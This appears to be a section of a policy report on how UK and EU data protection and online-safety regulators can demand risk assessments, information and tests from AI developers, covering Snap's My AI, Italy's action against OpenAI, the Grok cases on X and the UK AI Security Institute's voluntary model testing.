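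### The duty to assess before using personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Article 35 applies when a company plans to use personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. Before it starts, the company must write a data protection impact assessment that covers:

- what it will do with the data, and why;
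- whether this is necessary and proportionate;
- the risks to people;
- how it will reduce those risks.

If a high risk remains, Article 36 requires the developer to consult the regulator before going ahead. The regulator has up to eight weeks to give its advice, and can take six more in complicated cases. The developer itself judges whether a high risk remains, and if it is six weeks from release, it would much prefer to avoid this wait by concluding that none does.

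Article 35 does not prescribe any tests, but it is hard to estimate a risk without running one. Suppose the developer asks its model 10,000 questions about private individuals, and the model gives a real home address 12 times. If users asked a million such questions a month, the model would give a real home address about 1,200 times a month.

Data protection regulators can order a company to provide information and give them access to its data, premises and computers. They can also limit or ban its use of personal data. A 2025 law lets Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), make a company commission a report from an outside expert approved by the ICO. Regulators can fine a company that defies an order up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher.

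These powers might reach model weights (level 5). The EU's data regulators said in a December 2024 joint opinion that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so the weights could count as personal data. But a regulator would usually learn more about leaks of personal data by querying the model than by taking a copy of the weights.

### Snap's My AI

Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, launched its My AI chatbot for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for everyone on 19 April, according to the ICO's *Other decisions* (2024). The chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology. Snap produced its first impact assessment only three days before the launch, according to Anthony Collins' *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*.

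The ICO opened an investigation in June. In October it provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the chatbot's risks before launch, particularly to users aged 13 to 17 (ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023)). Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in Britain at the time. A final notice could have stopped Snap from using their data in the chatbot.

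Slaughter and May's *Insights from the ICO's Snap decision on GenAI enforcement* reports that the first four versions of Snap's assessment fell short. The fourth rated the likelihood and severity of each harm in a brief table without explaining the ratings. Snap then revised it, and the ICO accepted the new version, dated 22 November 2023, in its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (May 2024). The ICO also found that Snap had not broken the duty to consult and took no further action.

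Snap completed an adequate assessment almost nine months after launching the chatbot, and the ICO never ordered it to withdraw the product. The investigation led to a better assessment, which a voluntary request might not have achieved. But the ICO examined how Snap used people's data in its own product, not what OpenAI's model could do when others used it.

The ICO has since dealt with developers more directly, mostly by negotiation. According to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026), ten leading AI companies committed in October 2026 to improving their data protection after the ICO called for evidence. The ICO is now turning to AI agents, and one of its officials warned that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

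### Italy's action against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, moved much faster than the ICO. On 20 March 2023, a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, when ChatGPT had been available for four months, the Garante issued an emergency ban on OpenAI's use of Italians' data. The ban led OpenAI to take ChatGPT off the Italian market for about four weeks (level 6).

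In November 2024 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public awareness campaign. The Garante concluded that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not told people enough about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI on 18 March 2026. When a company operates in several EU countries, the GDPR gives the leading role to the regulator in the country where it has its main EU establishment. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, before the Garante imposed the fine, so the court held that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction (Rijo, in *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* stresses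 that the court did not find OpenAI innocent. The annulment removed what Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the only final GDPR enforcement decision on generative AI by any European authority.

After this ruling, a developer with its main EU office in Dublin can expect to deal mainly with the Irish regulator. If other national regulators can show an urgent risk to people's data rights, they can still take measures on their own territory for up to three months, which is long enough to disrupt a launch.

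### Information powers over platforms

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search services, pornography sites and services where users share content with each other. A platform must assess the risk that its users will encounter illegal content, and must do so again before significantly changing its design or operation.

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, can send a company a notice demanding any information it needs for its online-safety work. Section 100 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom require a company to generate new information, or to run a specified test while Ofcom watches remotely. This is an express power to order a new test (level 3), but only for services within the Act. Ignoring a notice is an offence and can lead to a fine. In September 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for not answering a request (Ofcom,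 2026).

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess certain risks to society every year, and again before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The European Commission can request information, interview people, inspect premises and impose interim measures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026). The Commission can also make a platform explain how it designed and tested its algorithms.

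### Grok on X

xAI's chatbot, Grok, is available on its own and inside the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users used it to alter photographs of real people, including children, to make them appear undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexualized images of children at 23,000 or more. Regulators in London, Brussels and Dublin opened cases within weeks.

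Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, opened an investigation on 12 January and sent binding information requests the next week. Ofcom is investigating, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026).

In February Ofcom also announced that its researchers would test how Grok behaved on X, using Ofcom's own accounts and devices (Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*). They could do this without X's help because Grok was already public. To test an unreleased feature, Ofcom would have to use its formal powers.

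The investigation found a different fault, which was that unverified accounts could in certain circumstances see some pornography that X had put behind age checks. X fixed this, and on 14 October Ofcom set aside the questions about protecting children to focus on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with no provisional findings and another update due by the end of the year. X could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

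Ofcom could not investigate xAI for illegal images that people made with the version of Grok that is separate from X. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if it deals with one user at a time, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot produce pornography. The Act also generally exempts images that a covered chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless the images are pornographic or users can share them with each other on the service. Ofcom can therefore order tests of Grok mainly through X.

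The European Commission had been asking X about Grok since September 2025. In January 2026 it ordered the company to keep its internal records on Grok until the end of the year, and on 26 January it opened a formal case. The Commission asks about assessment before launch more directly than Ofcom does. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it asks whether X carried out a special risk assessment of Grok's features, and sent it to the Commission, before deploying them.

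X's published reports suggest that it may not have done so. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. A serious weakness of self-assessment is that a platform can leave its riskiest feature out of the report, and a regulator may notice only after the harm.

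The Commission had not decided its case on X's Grok by 3 December 2026. That day, it provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It had opened that case in April 2024. The Commission said Meta needed to carry out such an assessment, and Meta can respond before any final decision (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). If the Grok case moves at the same pace, X would receive provisional findings in late summer 2028.

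Data protection law fills part of the gap that Ofcom described. The ICO (2026) opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. They cover how xAI developed Grok, how X used it, and whether the companies built in safeguards against harmful images made from personal data. Of the Grok cases, these investigations come closest to examining the model itself.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced its own inquiry into X two weeks later. If X did not properly assess the risks before letting Grok edit people's photographs, the Irish regulator could find that it broke Article 35 too. Neither data regulator appears to have announced a decision.

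### What the imagined developer would have to write

Suppose the imagined developer plans to launch its chatbot in Britain and the EU in six weeks. Under the GDPR, it must assess the risks and record them before anyone asks, whereas an American demand for a report normally starts with an official's request and covers what the company already knows. But the GDPR assessment would cover matters such as leaked addresses and children's conversations, and would mostly leave out the developer's mixed results on pathogens.

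Data regulators can act before a release, because training a model on personal data counts as using that data. They would mostly ask where the data came from and whether the developer had a right to use it. But they have mainly pursued products that people were already using, as have the American states suing OpenAI.

The EU's Digital Services Act could cover a model's dangerous capabilities if a very large platform added the model to its service. Such a platform must assess risks that include harm to public security and public health. The European Commission could argue that a chatbot able to help with a biological attack creates both risks, and that the platform must assess them before launch. The Commission has not made that argument about Grok, and it could not use the argument against a developer that sells its model only to businesses.

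### Testing by agreement in Britain

In Britain, testing for these dangers falls mainly to the AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department. It tests frontier models, sometimes before release, for skill at hacking and for knowledge that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It also tries to break the models' safeguards.

The UK's AI Security Institute gets access to models by agreement with developers. It has no legal power to demand a model or a red-team report, or to delay a release. Its test of Mythos therefore depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and it could not insist on continued access when the American export order cut off foreign users in June 2026. Ofcom and the ICO could not easily have obtained access for it, because they can use their powers only for their own work on online safety and personal data.
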